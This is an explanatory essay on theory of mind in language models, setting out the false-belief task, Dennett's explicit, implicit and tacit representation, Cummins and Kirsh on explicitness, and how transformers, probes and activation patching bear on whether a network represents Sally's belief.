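# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of other agents' beliefs in neural networks

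## What does it take to track another person's belief?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents and to use those attributions, most often to predict their behavior. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and the models often answer correctly. Their correct answers leave open how the models produce them and whether anything inside the models represents what the other person believes.

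In a short story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, she will look in the basket, because she has no way of knowing that Anne moved it.

A system could answer "basket" in different ways. It might hold an internal state that means "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and consult it when asked. It might have no such state but keep a record of what happened and who saw it, and work out Sally's belief from that record when needed. Or it might be built so that stories like this one lead to the right answer, with no separate state that represents Sally's belief. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers call these cases explicit, implicit and tacit representation, among other names.

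### The false-belief task

The story comes from a standard experiment in developmental psychology. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original in 1983, with a boy called Maxi and a piece of chocolate. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it into the Sally and Anne version, which they acted out with dolls for 61 children. They asked where Sally would look for her marble, where the marble really was, and where it had been in the beginning. Every child answered the last two questions, which were controls, correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children (average age about four and a half) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed on both trials. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed both times, always pointing to the marble's actual location.

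A test of belief tracking needs a false belief because an observer can often predict what someone with a true belief will do from the facts alone. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to Dennett and other commentators on the early chimpanzee work. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, an observer can predict that the person will search the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is. If the person wrongly believes the chocolate is somewhere else, that prediction fails.

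Bloom and German still think the false-belief task is a poor test, mainly because a child who understands beliefs can fail it. Three-year-olds fail it, but they also fail a version in which someone photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks the child what the photograph shows. Nobody in that version has a false belief, so the difficulty may lie in the memory load or in ignoring how things really are. Bloom and German do accept that passing the task is informative.

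*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies to language models two conditions that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set for a valid test. The task must require distinguishing the other agent's mental state from one's own knowledge, and the tester must be able to rule out simpler processes, such as associative learning or keyword matching. The Sally story does well on the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* mentions a simpler process from the infant literature, the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it. This rule also gives the correct answer for Sally, the basket.

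A tester can detect reliance on that rule by changing the story. Suppose Anne telephones Sally and tells her the marble is in the box. Sally last saw it in the basket, but she will now look in the box, and a system that uses only that rule will get this wrong. Someone could then add a clause about telephone calls, and the tester could invent another variation. Each round rules out some shortcuts, and a system that passes many rounds with unfamiliar stories probably has something more general than a list of clauses. But these tests do little to distinguish the routes described above. A system that stores Sally's belief and a system that works it out when asked can give identical answers to every variation, and in principle so can a system whose construction just happens to produce the right output.

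*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example from another test. Researchers credit an animal with recognising itself in a mirror if it touches a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its sensory field. The robot would pass, but we shouldn't conclude that it recognises itself, or that children who pass must be following the same instruction.

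The tests do measure what the philosopher Stephen Butterfill calls *tracking* in *Tracking and Representing Others’ Mental States*. You track someone's mental state if some process in you depends, non-accidentally, on whether she is in that state. Representing the state is one way to do this, but there are others. For example, you can track what a person sees, within limits, by representing only her line of sight. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) give the example of a woman who has no concept of toxins but avoids food that smells foul. Her behaviour tracks toxicity, though she represents odour. They ask whether someone could similarly track a belief by representing something other than the belief itself.

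Behaviour can still be evidence about representation. Butterfill thinks we can infer what a creature represents from what it tracks, but the inference is never logically guaranteed and requires weighing rival hypotheses. He also thinks it unreasonable to withhold the conclusion until we have ruled out an imaginary demon with unlimited capacities that predicts all behaviour without being aware of minds.

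Response times can also help, at least in people. Butterfill and Apperly review an experiment in which adults took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker had a false belief about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to their task. The adults seem to have attributed the belief without being asked. In another experiment, adults answered an unexpected question about somebody's belief more slowly than a matched question about reality, so they seem to have worked out the belief when asked. Butterfill and Apperly accept both findings and conclude that some human belief tracking is automatic and some is not. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* describes automatic tracking using "belief files", which people keep in parallel with their own picture of the world and in a similar format. This is close to the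 first route in the Sally case, a stored state with the other person's belief as its content.

### Two criteria for having a theory of mind

On a *behavioural* criterion, a system has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states correctly across a suitable range of situations. Hu and colleagues describe one version, in which a model qualifies if its answers match people's. Philosophers have held related views about belief itself. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, explains Dennett's version with a Labrador that fetches its leash whenever its owner says "Walkies!". On this view, the pattern in the dog's behaviour makes it true that the dog expects a walk, even if a different inner condition produces the leash-fetching on each occasion. Someone who applies this view to theory of mind will care how wide and robust a system's successes are, and will treat its internal organisation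 as a separate question.

On a *representationalist* criterion, a system tracks another agent's belief only if it has internal states that represent that belief, so correct behaviour is not enough. Baron-Cohen and colleagues assumed something like this when they wrote that a theory of mind is impossible without second-order representations, which are representations of how somebody else represents things. Wimmer and Perner put it more strongly, in an abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, writing that understanding another person's wrong belief requires "explicit representation of the wrongness of this person's belief". Butterfill and Apperly draw the same distinction between theory of mind *abilities*, which exploit facts about other minds, and theory of mind *cognition*, which involves representing mental states as such. They also describe an intermediate case, in which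 a creature passes many false-belief tasks by representing simpler, belief-like relations between agents and objects.

The representationalist criterion differs from another that Hu and colleagues discuss, which requires a model to use the same computations as people do. A network that represented Sally's belief but computed that representation differently from people would meet only the first criterion.

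### Vehicle and content

A representation has a *vehicle*, the physical or computational thing that does the representing, and a *content*, which is what it represents. In Ryder's example, a bust of Julius Caesar, the vehicle is a shaped slab of marble and the content is Caesar. The written name "Julius Caesar" can refer to the same man, though it looks nothing like him. In a brain the vehicle might be a pattern of neural firing, and in an artificial network a pattern of numbers. Finding a representation of Sally's belief in a network therefore means finding a state that varies with what she believes and that the rest of the system uses accordingly. That state need not resemble a basket or a sentence about Sally.

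"The marble is in the basket" and "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" are different contents, and in the story the first is false while the second is true. A state that represents only the basket has neither content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, if *Sally* and *basket* are both active, the system could be representing that she put something there, that she will look there, or that she believes something about the place.

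"Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a *belief attribution*, which concerns one agent and one proposition. "People who did not see a change do not know of it" is a general principle about how beliefs work. A system may hold the two in different ways. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper writes down 42 but normally does not write down the rule for carrying, though the rule governs what she does. Butterfill and Apperly similarly describe a creature that represents belief-like states of particular agents, but they think it is unlikely to represent the principles of their theory explicitly. A finding about how a system holds the attribution therefore does not settle how it holds the principle, or vice versa.

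### How a transformer processes the story

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each token position has a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds its result, so an early layer's contribution can remain available to much later layers.

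A layer has two main parts. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions. It computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value encodes the information to be passed on. For a position i, the layer compares the query q_i with the key k_j of each position j up to and including i. It gives position j a weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the dimension of the key vectors and the weights sum to one, and uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. It then applies a linear map to this sum and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Most layers run many of these operations in parallel, and each one is called an *attention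 head*. The second part, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), is a small neural network that processes the vector at each position separately and adds its output to the residual stream.

Suppose the text ends with "Sally will look for the marble in the". At the last position a head might form a query that matches the key at the word "basket", near the start of the story, and copy that word's value forward. The model would then answer "basket". Whether it had represented Sally's belief would depend on why the query matched. It might have matched because other layers had marked the basket as the place where Sally thinks the marble is, or merely because "basket" stood close to Sally's name. (This is an illustration of the mechanism, and real models may do neither.)

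Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so nothing the network computes at the words "Sally leaves the room" can depend on a question that comes three sentences later. If a state at a position before the question encodes Sally's belief, the model formed that state without using the question.

The *weights* are the numbers that determine how a model computes queries, keys, values and everything else. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The *activations* are the temporary values the network computes while it processes a particular text. Chalmers makes a matching distinction between attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, and standing attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which it would encode in its weights. A story made up this morning cannot be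 in the weights, so if a model has a vehicle for what Sally believes in that story, the vehicle must form as the model processes the text. The weights can, however, hold general knowledge about seeing and believing that the model learned in training.

Content can also sit in the text a model generates. A transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If the model writes "Sally did not see Anne move the marble" before answering, those words become part of its input, and a person can read them too.

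### Looking inside, and whose belief it is

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) sorts evidence about machine cognition into three kinds. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model answers, representational evidence concerns what information its activations encode, and mechanistic evidence concerns whether that information has a causal role in the answers. Most representational and mechanistic evidence comes from two tools.

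A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as where Sally thinks the marble is, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on stories that were not in its training data, the information can be decoded from the activations. However, a powerful probe may be solving the task itself, and the network may not use the information.

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, replaces activations in one run of a network with those from another run, such as one in which Sally watched Anne move the marble. If those activations carry Sally's belief, the answer should change from "basket" to "box". Such a change is evidence that the activations help to produce the answer.

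Both tools can pick up the wrong belief. In the Sally story, they might pick up where the marble actually is instead of where Sally thinks it is. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the marble's actual location as the belief of an omniscient reader. We can call it the model's own belief only if the model has beliefs, which depends partly on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories of belief in order of how much inner structure they require, and finds that almost all of them allow language agents (programs that can act and are built around a language model) to have beliefs.

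We can ask whether a system represents Sally's belief without settling that dispute. A printed page can represent her as thinking the marble is in the basket, even though the page has no beliefs. A system might also represent the world accurately without representing what anyone else believes about it. The sixteen children who pointed to the marble knew where it was, but their answer didn't show that they knew where Sally thought it was. Similarly, a probe that recovers the marble's true location from a network shows at most that the network represents that location.

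## What separates explicit, implicit and tacit representation?

Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in *Styles of Mental Representation*, a 1983 essay he later reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*. He asked how computers represent things, hoping to learn something about people. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, reads the essay partly as a complaint that cognitive scientists had focused too much on explicit representations, perhaps because those are the ones people handle when they write programs.

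The categories concern how a system holds information, not whether it is conscious of that information. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that most of what the human visual system processes can never become conscious, yet he thinks the brain represents much of it explicitly.

### Explicit representation

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. Under this definition, the system must contain a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in "the functionally relevant place in the system". The object must have a semantics, so that there is a fact about what it means, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it.

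Suppose a program that follows the Sally story stores the line "Sally: marble in basket" and looks it up when someone asks about her. That line meets all the conditions. The same words in a source code comment, which the computer skips, would be in the wrong place. In a file that the program never opens, they would still have a meaning, but nothing in the program would use them. A successful probe does not show that a network meets this last condition, that some part of the system uses the representation.

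Steiner argues that explicit representation need not resemble writing, although Dennett's talk of formulas and strings suggests that it does. On Steiner's definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it then contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The same neurons can belong to the structures for several contents, provided that the whole pattern for one content is not also the whole pattern for another. If two contents share all their physical parts, we cannot assign the state a single meaning, and Steiner says that it represents neither explicitly. He thinks this applies to much of what neural networks store in their connection weights, since a single weight helps to store many pieces of general knowledge. A pattern of activation, by contrast, could be explicit on his definition even if every number in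 it also contributed to other patterns.

David Kirsh argued that whether information is explicit depends on how quickly the system can get at it, so a stored formula would not count as explicit if the system needed a long time to unpack it.

### Implicit and potentially explicit information

A system represents something *implicitly*, in Dennett's sense, if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Spitzer's example is a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. It implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that inference. Likewise, a page listing Euclid's axioms implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

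A page cannot derive anything, so Dennett needed another term for what a system can work out. He calls information *potentially explicit* if the system does not now represent it explicitly but can derive it and make it explicit. Potentially explicit information is not quite a subset of implicit information, as the programming language Prolog shows.

In Prolog, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine tries to derive answers from them. Suppose a program contains the rule "X is married to Y if Y is married to X", followed by the fact "Ann is married to Bob". Together these imply that Bob is married to Ann. But standard Prolog tries the entries in order and follows each line of reasoning to its end before trying another. If someone asks whether Bob is married to Ann, the rule turns the question into whether Ann is married to Bob, then turns that back into the original question. The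 machine loops without ever reaching the fact, so the answer is implicit in the program but, for this machine, not potentially explicit.

Prolog also passes arithmetic to the computer's own adding routines. A program whose only facts are that Sally has 17 marbles and Anne has 25 can therefore report that they have 42 between them, although nothing in its facts or rules describes how to add. The total is potentially explicit but does not follow from the stored facts and rules by ordinary logic. (Someone who counts arithmetic as part of logic will disagree. What is implicit depends on which logic we choose.)

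A system's records about an agent usually don't logically imply what that agent believes. Suppose a system has recorded that Sally put the marble in the basket and was out of the room when Anne moved it. These facts don't imply that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, because she may have forgotten, or Anne may have phoned to tell her. If the system draws that conclusion anyway, by a rule of thumb, it makes explicit something that was never implicit in its records. The attribution is implicit only if the system also stores a general statement, such as "people go on believing what they last saw unless they forget or learn otherwise", and the information that Sally has done neither.

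Implicit information that a system cannot derive does not seem to explain anything the system does. In Dennett's example of a murder in Trafalgar Square, four people have quite different explicit information, all of which implies the same proposition about the murder. We can predict that they will give the same answer if we ask whether the proposition is true. Chandler replies that the prediction works because each of them can derive the proposition when prompted, so potentially explicit information explains their shared answer. He suspends judgement on whether implicit information could matter in any other way until someone produces a clear example. The page of axioms fits his point, since it implies every theorem but cannot derive any of them.

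### Tacit representation

Dennett asked whether a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic explicitly, implicitly or tacitly, and made it his model of *tacit* representation. When someone enters 2 + 2, Spitzer explains, the calculator has explicit representations of the question, the answer and various interim results. But it does not look up a line that reads "2 + 2 = 4", and it has no stored axioms from which that line would follow. Engineers built the circuits so that the outputs conform to arithmetic. A calculator that worked from a stored table of sums could give the same answers, but the entries in its table would be explicit because it would look them up.

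Dennett conceded, as quoted by Chandler, that he had given "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning he had pointed to examples. Spitzer tries to generalise from them. On her account, a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system some disposition. The calculator adds because of its circuitry, without reading that circuitry for instructions.

Deciding which rule a system represents tacitly can be hard. Chandler discusses a neural network, described by Paul Smolensky, that follows Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). A network that learns from a limited set of examples may only approximate the law, so we need a reason to credit it with Ohm's law rather than the slightly different formula that its outputs fit. Chandler answers that the network's function is to produce outputs that agree with Ohm's law. This answer is less helpful for a language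 model, because much of its training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text represents anyone's beliefs correctly.

Tacit information can also be temporary. Dennett described an automatic elevator that switches between a workday program and a program for nights and weekends. While the workday program runs, the elevator behaves suitably for a workday, though it need not contain any statement of what day it is. Similarly, tacit information in a neural network might lie in its activations as well as its weights, because a temporary state might change how the network computes without the network reading that state.

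Dennett thought systems built from such routines might need explicit representations as they became more complex. If each routine responds to its own cue and they share no record, one routine cannot easily use what another has detected. A system could use a single record of what Sally thinks to predict both where she will look and whether the empty basket will surprise her.

### Why some know-how has to be tacit

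A system cannot explicitly represent everything it knows. Dennett credited this point to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and Lewis Carroll had made a version of it in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise.

Suppose a system stores the sentences "Sally last saw the marble in the basket" and "If someone last saw a thing in a place, she thinks it is there". The system can't conclude that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket until some process combines the two. We could add a third sentence, "If the first two sentences are true, then Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", but some process would still have to apply it to the other two. If every process had to read an explicit rule to run, it would need a further rule for applying that rule, and so on. A system that does anything must therefore contain some process that runs without reading a rule.

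Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, among the strongest defenders of explicit representation, held that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols. Steiner notes that even they required explicit representation for what a computation operates on, but not for all the rules it follows, because hardwired processes must ultimately carry out the rules.

The argument shows only that some know-how must be tacit, and this could be as little as the ability to fetch an instruction from memory and carry it out. Everything else, including the principles that connect seeing with believing, could still be stored as sentences. The argument has even less bearing on the attribution "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", which is not a rule. To claim that a particular system holds these principles or this attribution tacitly, one needs evidence about that system.

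### The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early"

Dennett's best-known example of inexplicit information comes from the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

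In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) is concerned with the representations that exist when a program runs rather than the sentences in its code. The code might contain the rule "in circumstance C, set the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece". If C tends to arise early, while the queen is still on the board, the running system will explicitly form the goal of deploying the queen, although the code never mentions queens. Cummins finds this case uninteresting, so he assumes that the system never forms such a goal, even temporarily, and asks how it could still contain the information.

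The information may be *control-implicit*, meaning that it follows from the point the program has reached. Cummins imagines a system for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. If it is now checking the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, even if the system has no record of this in memory.

The chess program could work in a similar way. Suppose it checks its pieces from least to most valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. The designer meant this to keep the queen from moving early. But suppose its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of the game. Few early pawn and knight moves score well, so the program soon turns to the queen. In effect, it assumes that the other moves are not aggressive enough.

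Chandler thinks it is clearer to say that the chess program tacitly *wants* its queen out, because early deployment is a function of its behaviour. That might suit a program designed to bring the queen out, but not this one, where the early queen moves are a side effect that the designer was trying to prevent.

Information can also be *domain-implicit*, meaning that it lies partly in the environment. Cummins's example is a set of directions from your house to his: "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". The directions carry information about where he lives, since you could fairly complain that he gave you the wrong information if they took you to the bus depot. But you can't deduce his address from them, even if you know your own. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you would have to follow both sets, on the ground or on a detailed map, to tell whether he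 and Paul live in the same place.

In the chess case, the program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit in ways that force its queen out. The goal of bringing out the queen would then be the opponent's rather than the program's.

Tests of belief tracking can create domain-implicit information by accident. If the character in every test story thinks the object is in the first container, a program that always names the first container will get every answer right because of how the stories were written.

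### Executing a rule and representing it

The chess program might also contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program therefore thinks it should do so, although this looks like the clearest case for saying that it does. He argues that the program *executes* the rule without *representing* it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The program does represent other things, such as the positions of the pieces, because some of its instructions create records of the game and store them for later use.

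The instruction is stored in a file on the computer's disk, but that file represents the rule to the interpreter, the separate piece of software that reads it to run the chess program, and not to the chess program itself. Similarly, a language model's weights are stored in a file as explicit numbers. The software that runs the model reads those numbers, but it doesn't follow that the model reads them as information about anything.

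Cummins allows that a system can know a rule for action if it has the rule in memory. A novice who believes that unplugged appliances won't start has to infer from this that she should check the plug. An expert may just remember the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins thinks these are different pieces of knowledge, and that they lead to different speeds and errors. But if the system only executes the rule as an instruction, he doesn't count it as knowledge.

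He gives three conditions that information must meet to count as a system's knowledge or belief. It must be represented in the system at run time, it must be available as a premise in reasoning, and the system must be able to assess it against evidence and revise it. He presents these conditions as necessary but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. Inexplicit information doesn't meet them, and he won't call it even tacit belief. But he thinks it is indispensable for explaining behaviour, because a system's representations have no effect until the system executes an instruction that uses them.

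### Is tacit representation a kind of representation?

Dennett would say the calculator represents arithmetic tacitly, and Cummins would say it merely executes the rules. They could agree on every detail of the circuitry, so we might wonder whether "tacit representation" refers to a kind of representation or the lack of one.

The term "tacit" can describe two situations. In one, a device conforms to a rule because of how somebody built it, and no part of it corresponds to the rule. A boomerang conforms to the laws of aerodynamics in this way, and nobody thinks that it contains a representation of them. In the other, the rule is a separable component, such as a line of a program that a programmer could find, remove or replace. The rule is not explicit, implicit or potentially explicit for the running program, because that line isn't among the program's data. Dennett's calculator and elevator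 suggest the first situation, and if that is all he meant, his scheme has no clear place for the second. Ramsey (2009), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, is among those who doubt that tacit representation is really representation.

Spitzer defends the category against a slightly different objection, that only propositions can be represented and skills cannot. She borrows two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A representation must carry information about something, and it must have the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because that is not its function. Spitzer thinks it reasonable to say that someone who has learned to do a flip turn in a swimming pool has gained information about how to do it. The calculator's circuits similarly carry information about how to add, and their designers gave them the function of carrying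 it.

I don't think this fully answers the worry. In the technical sense that Spitzer begins with, a state carries information about a property if instances of the property reliably cause the state. The truths of arithmetic never vary or cause anything, so she has to use an everyday sense of "information", which she admits is vague. The condition about function is also easy to meet. Somebody shaped the boomerang to come back, and in the everyday sense its shape seems to carry information about how to do that. We could reply that the shape's function is to make the boomerang return, not to carry information, but then we would need a reason to describe the calculator's circuits differently.

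According to Chandler, Dretske used a stricter condition. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. It has an internal state for the light and another for its hunger, but none that means "pressing the lever when the light flashes brings food". Dretske was willing to say that the rat tacitly believes this, but only because its disposition to press the lever links states that already have content of their own. That condition would exclude the boomerang, and Chandler doubts that Dennett would accept it.

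Even if Spitzer is right, her defence covers only part of what we want to know about Sally. Spitzer assigns knowledge *that* something is so to explicit and implicit representation, and knowledge of *how* to do something to tacit representation. A system could then tacitly represent how to predict people who have missed an event, but "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is knowledge-that, so it would have to be represented explicitly or implicitly. Dennett's elevator and Cummins's circuit tester are harder to fit into this division, because each seems to hold a particular fact, that it is a workday or that the power supply is fine, without representing it explicitly.

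### Four programs that answer "basket"

Four simple programs, all of which get the Sally story right, show how the categories apply.

The *belief table* has a row for each character. When Sally puts the marble in the basket, the program writes "basket" in her row. When Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, the program updates only the rows of the characters in the room. If someone asks where Sally thinks the marble is, the program reads her row. The attribution is explicit before anyone asks. The principle that people don't learn of changes they miss is tacit, because the program carries it out as an instruction for updating the table but has no record of it.

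The *event log* records what happened and who was present, but not what anyone believed. When asked where Sally thinks the marble is, the program finds the last placement of the marble that Sally witnessed and writes "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" in its working memory. Until it writes that sentence, the attribution is only potentially explicit. The attribution is also implicit if the program stores a general principle that, together with the log, entails it. If the program has the principle only as an instruction, the attribution is derivable but not implicit, as is the total number of marbles.

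The *fixed circuit* takes in the whole story and the question at once and outputs where the object was when the character left. Its wiring tacitly embodies a crude principle about seeing and believing, just as the calculator's wiring tacitly embodies arithmetic. None of its interim states means that Sally thinks anything, so the attribution is tacit at most, and Cummins would say that the circuit doesn't represent it. A small change to the design would make the attribution explicit if it added a component that held "basket" as Sally's view for other circuits to use.

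The *answer list* contains the full text of many stories, each with the correct answer beside it. Its entries are explicit, like those in a table of sums. But an entry represents only that a word such as "basket" is the answer to a particular question about a particular text. The program does not represent any principle about belief, even tacitly, and it cannot answer if someone changes a sentence of the story.

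| Program | "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" | Principle about seeing and believing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief table | Explicit before the question | Tacit |
| Event log | Potentially explicit, then explicit once the program derives it | Tacit if an instruction, explicit if a stored sentence |
| Fixed circuit | Tacit at most | Tacit |
| Answer list | Absent, though the stored answer is explicit | Absent |

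On Cummins's conditions, an explicit row in the belief table isn't enough for a program to know what Sally thinks, though the table looks like the best candidate. Other parts of the program must be able to use the row to infer, for instance, that the empty basket will surprise her. The program must also be able to correct the row. If Anne phones Sally to say the marble is in the box and the row still reads "basket", it might be more accurate to call the row a record of where Sally last saw the marble.

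## How accessible must information be to count as explicit?

Suppose a program stores a table of what each character believes in a cipher, and needs an hour to decipher a row. Sally's row is still explicit on Dennett's definition, because the program has a mechanism for reading it. A second program keeps only a log of events and works out Sally's belief in a millisecond when asked. Until it does so, her belief is only potentially explicit. But someone interested in what each program can do with the information would probably rank Sally's belief as more explicit in the second program.

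In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that whether information is explicit depends on how readily a system can use it, and that whether an observer can see it written down is a poor guide.

### Speed of access

Kirsh described computation as a process of making implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 and the numeral "5" both refer to the number 5, and both are equally visible on the page. They differ in how much work they require, because a reader gets the number immediately from the numeral but has to calculate it from ∛125.

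Our idea of explicit information comes largely from written words, and Steiner lists four properties that Kirsh found in them. A word has a definite location and a definite meaning, it keeps that meaning when moved to another sentence, and people who know the language grasp the meaning without translating. Kirsh warned against assuming that mental representations have these properties just because words do. He gave most weight to access, and concluded, in a passage Steiner quotes, that what matters is how fast a system can retrieve and use information.

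He then replaced the four properties of words with four conditions on how a system handles its symbols. In Steiner's summary, they are:

1. The vehicles are easy to separate from one another.
2. It is trivial to tell which symbol a vehicle is and what it means.
3. The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within the attention span of the operation that reads it.
4. The information that a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it activates in constant time.

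An operation takes constant time if the number of steps doesn't grow with the amount of material. Fetching row 5 takes as long from a table of ten rows as from a table of a million, whereas searching an unsorted pile takes longer as the pile grows. A belief table would fail the separability condition if its rows ran together in one string and the program had to compute where Sally's entry ended and Anne's began.

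Under the fourth condition, whether a representation is explicit depends on which information is in question. Suppose a program can go straight from Sally's row to where she will look, but needs a long derivation to get from the row to whether the empty basket will surprise her. The row then explicitly encodes where she will look but not whether she will be surprised, even though her reaction also follows from what the program has stored.

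Kirsh later proposed that explicitness is a matter of degree, measured by how much computation a particular creature must do to extract the information. "The fifth root of 3125" encodes 5 less explicitly than "5" does. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still for most people, but someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can get the answer with a single lookup. The same expression can therefore be more explicit for one reader than for another, and can become more explicit for a reader with practice.

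### Is quick access enough?

Critics have objected that requiring information to be readable in constant time is far too strict, because it excludes nearly every sentence of natural language. Longer sentences take longer to read, so even "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" would fail the test, though most of us got our idea of explicit information from written sentences. Kirsh would accept some of this. He pointed out that "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence (it means that officers who are policed by other officers also police officers), yet most people can't grasp it without considerable work. But that example shows only that some sentences are hard to read, not that "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is one of them.

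We could relax the condition by considering only sentences of up to, say, twenty words. Then even the most convoluted sentence could be read within some fixed time, as long as the reader eventually understands it. "Constant time" describes how effort grows with the amount of material, so it is of very little use once we limit that amount.

Andy Clark, a philosopher who took a similar approach to Kirsh, judged how explicit information is by how easily the system can use it and how many different uses the system can make of it. Steiner objects that this measures what a system can access, when the question was what is present in it. For example, an early stage of vision might contain a state with its own format and its own effects on behaviour that no other process can use. By Clark's test, the state would not be explicit. Steiner thinks this confuses whether the state explicitly represents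 something with whether the creature as a whole knows it.

Steiner also distinguishes being accessible at a given time from being accessed at that time. A neural network can often use knowledge stored in its connection weights immediately, so a test based only on accessibility would count that knowledge as explicit even while the network was processing something unrelated. For Steiner, only states that are active now can be explicit. This objection matters more for general principles about seeing and believing, which a language model might hold in its weights, than for Sally's belief in a new story. It applies less to Kirsh than to Clark because, as Steiner reads him, Kirsh still required a distinct physical vehicle and added quick access as a further condition.

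Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, defend a position between the *structural* view, on which explicitness depends on what is present in the system, and the *process* view, on which it depends on what the system can do with what is present. They set three conditions for explicit information, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. They criticize earlier accounts for having little connection with psychology, and support their own with work by Annette Karmiloff-Smith, among others. She held that children often first know how to do something only as a routine for one task, and later recode that knowledge into forms that more of the mind can use.

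A view of this kind can handle the two programs at the beginning. The enciphered table meets the structural requirement because it has a vehicle for Sally's belief, but the information is hard to access. The program with the event log has no such vehicle until it derives the belief, however fast it does so. We don't need to decide which program is "more explicit" overall, because they differ in separate respects and we can report both.

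### Constant time in a transformer

A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, however long the story is. In a model with 80 layers, anything the model computes in one forward pass (one run through the layers) takes at most 80 rounds of attention and MLP. The total arithmetic grows with the length of the story, because each attention head compares a position with every earlier one, but the hardware can make those comparisons in parallel. So if we measure time in rounds, anything a transformer can compute in one pass takes constant time.

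This makes the criterion far too generous for a machine that reads the whole text in a fixed number of layers, although it was too strict for a person reading a sentence. If the model can answer "basket" in one pass, it extracts Sally's belief from the words of the story within a fixed number of rounds. The belief would therefore count as explicit in the input, before the model had processed it at all.

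It still separates what a model can do in one pass from what takes many. Suppose the characters in a story keep swapping the contents of five boxes, one of which holds a marble. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can always find the marble in a single pass when the series of swaps can be arbitrarily long. A model could keep track by writing down the marble's position after each swap, but a longer series would then take more passes. The Sally story has only one move, so for stories like hers we need a measure that makes distinctions within a single pass.

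One such measure is the number of layers the network still needs to make the information explicit. Suppose that at layer 10 a network has encoded where the marble started, whether it moved and whether Sally was watching, and that by layer 12 it has combined these into a state that represents her belief. At layer 10, her belief is two layers from being explicit. This measure is close to Kirsh's idea because it counts the processing that the system itself still has to do.

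Accessibility can also be measured by the simplest readout that recovers the information. A *linear readout* multiplies each number in an activation vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs "box" if the total exceeds a threshold and "basket" otherwise. Linear readouts are a natural starting point because, apart from a rescaling step, each attention head computes its queries, keys and values by linear maps of the residual stream, and each MLP also begins with a linear map. A later component could therefore, in principle, extract in its first operation whatever a linear readout can.

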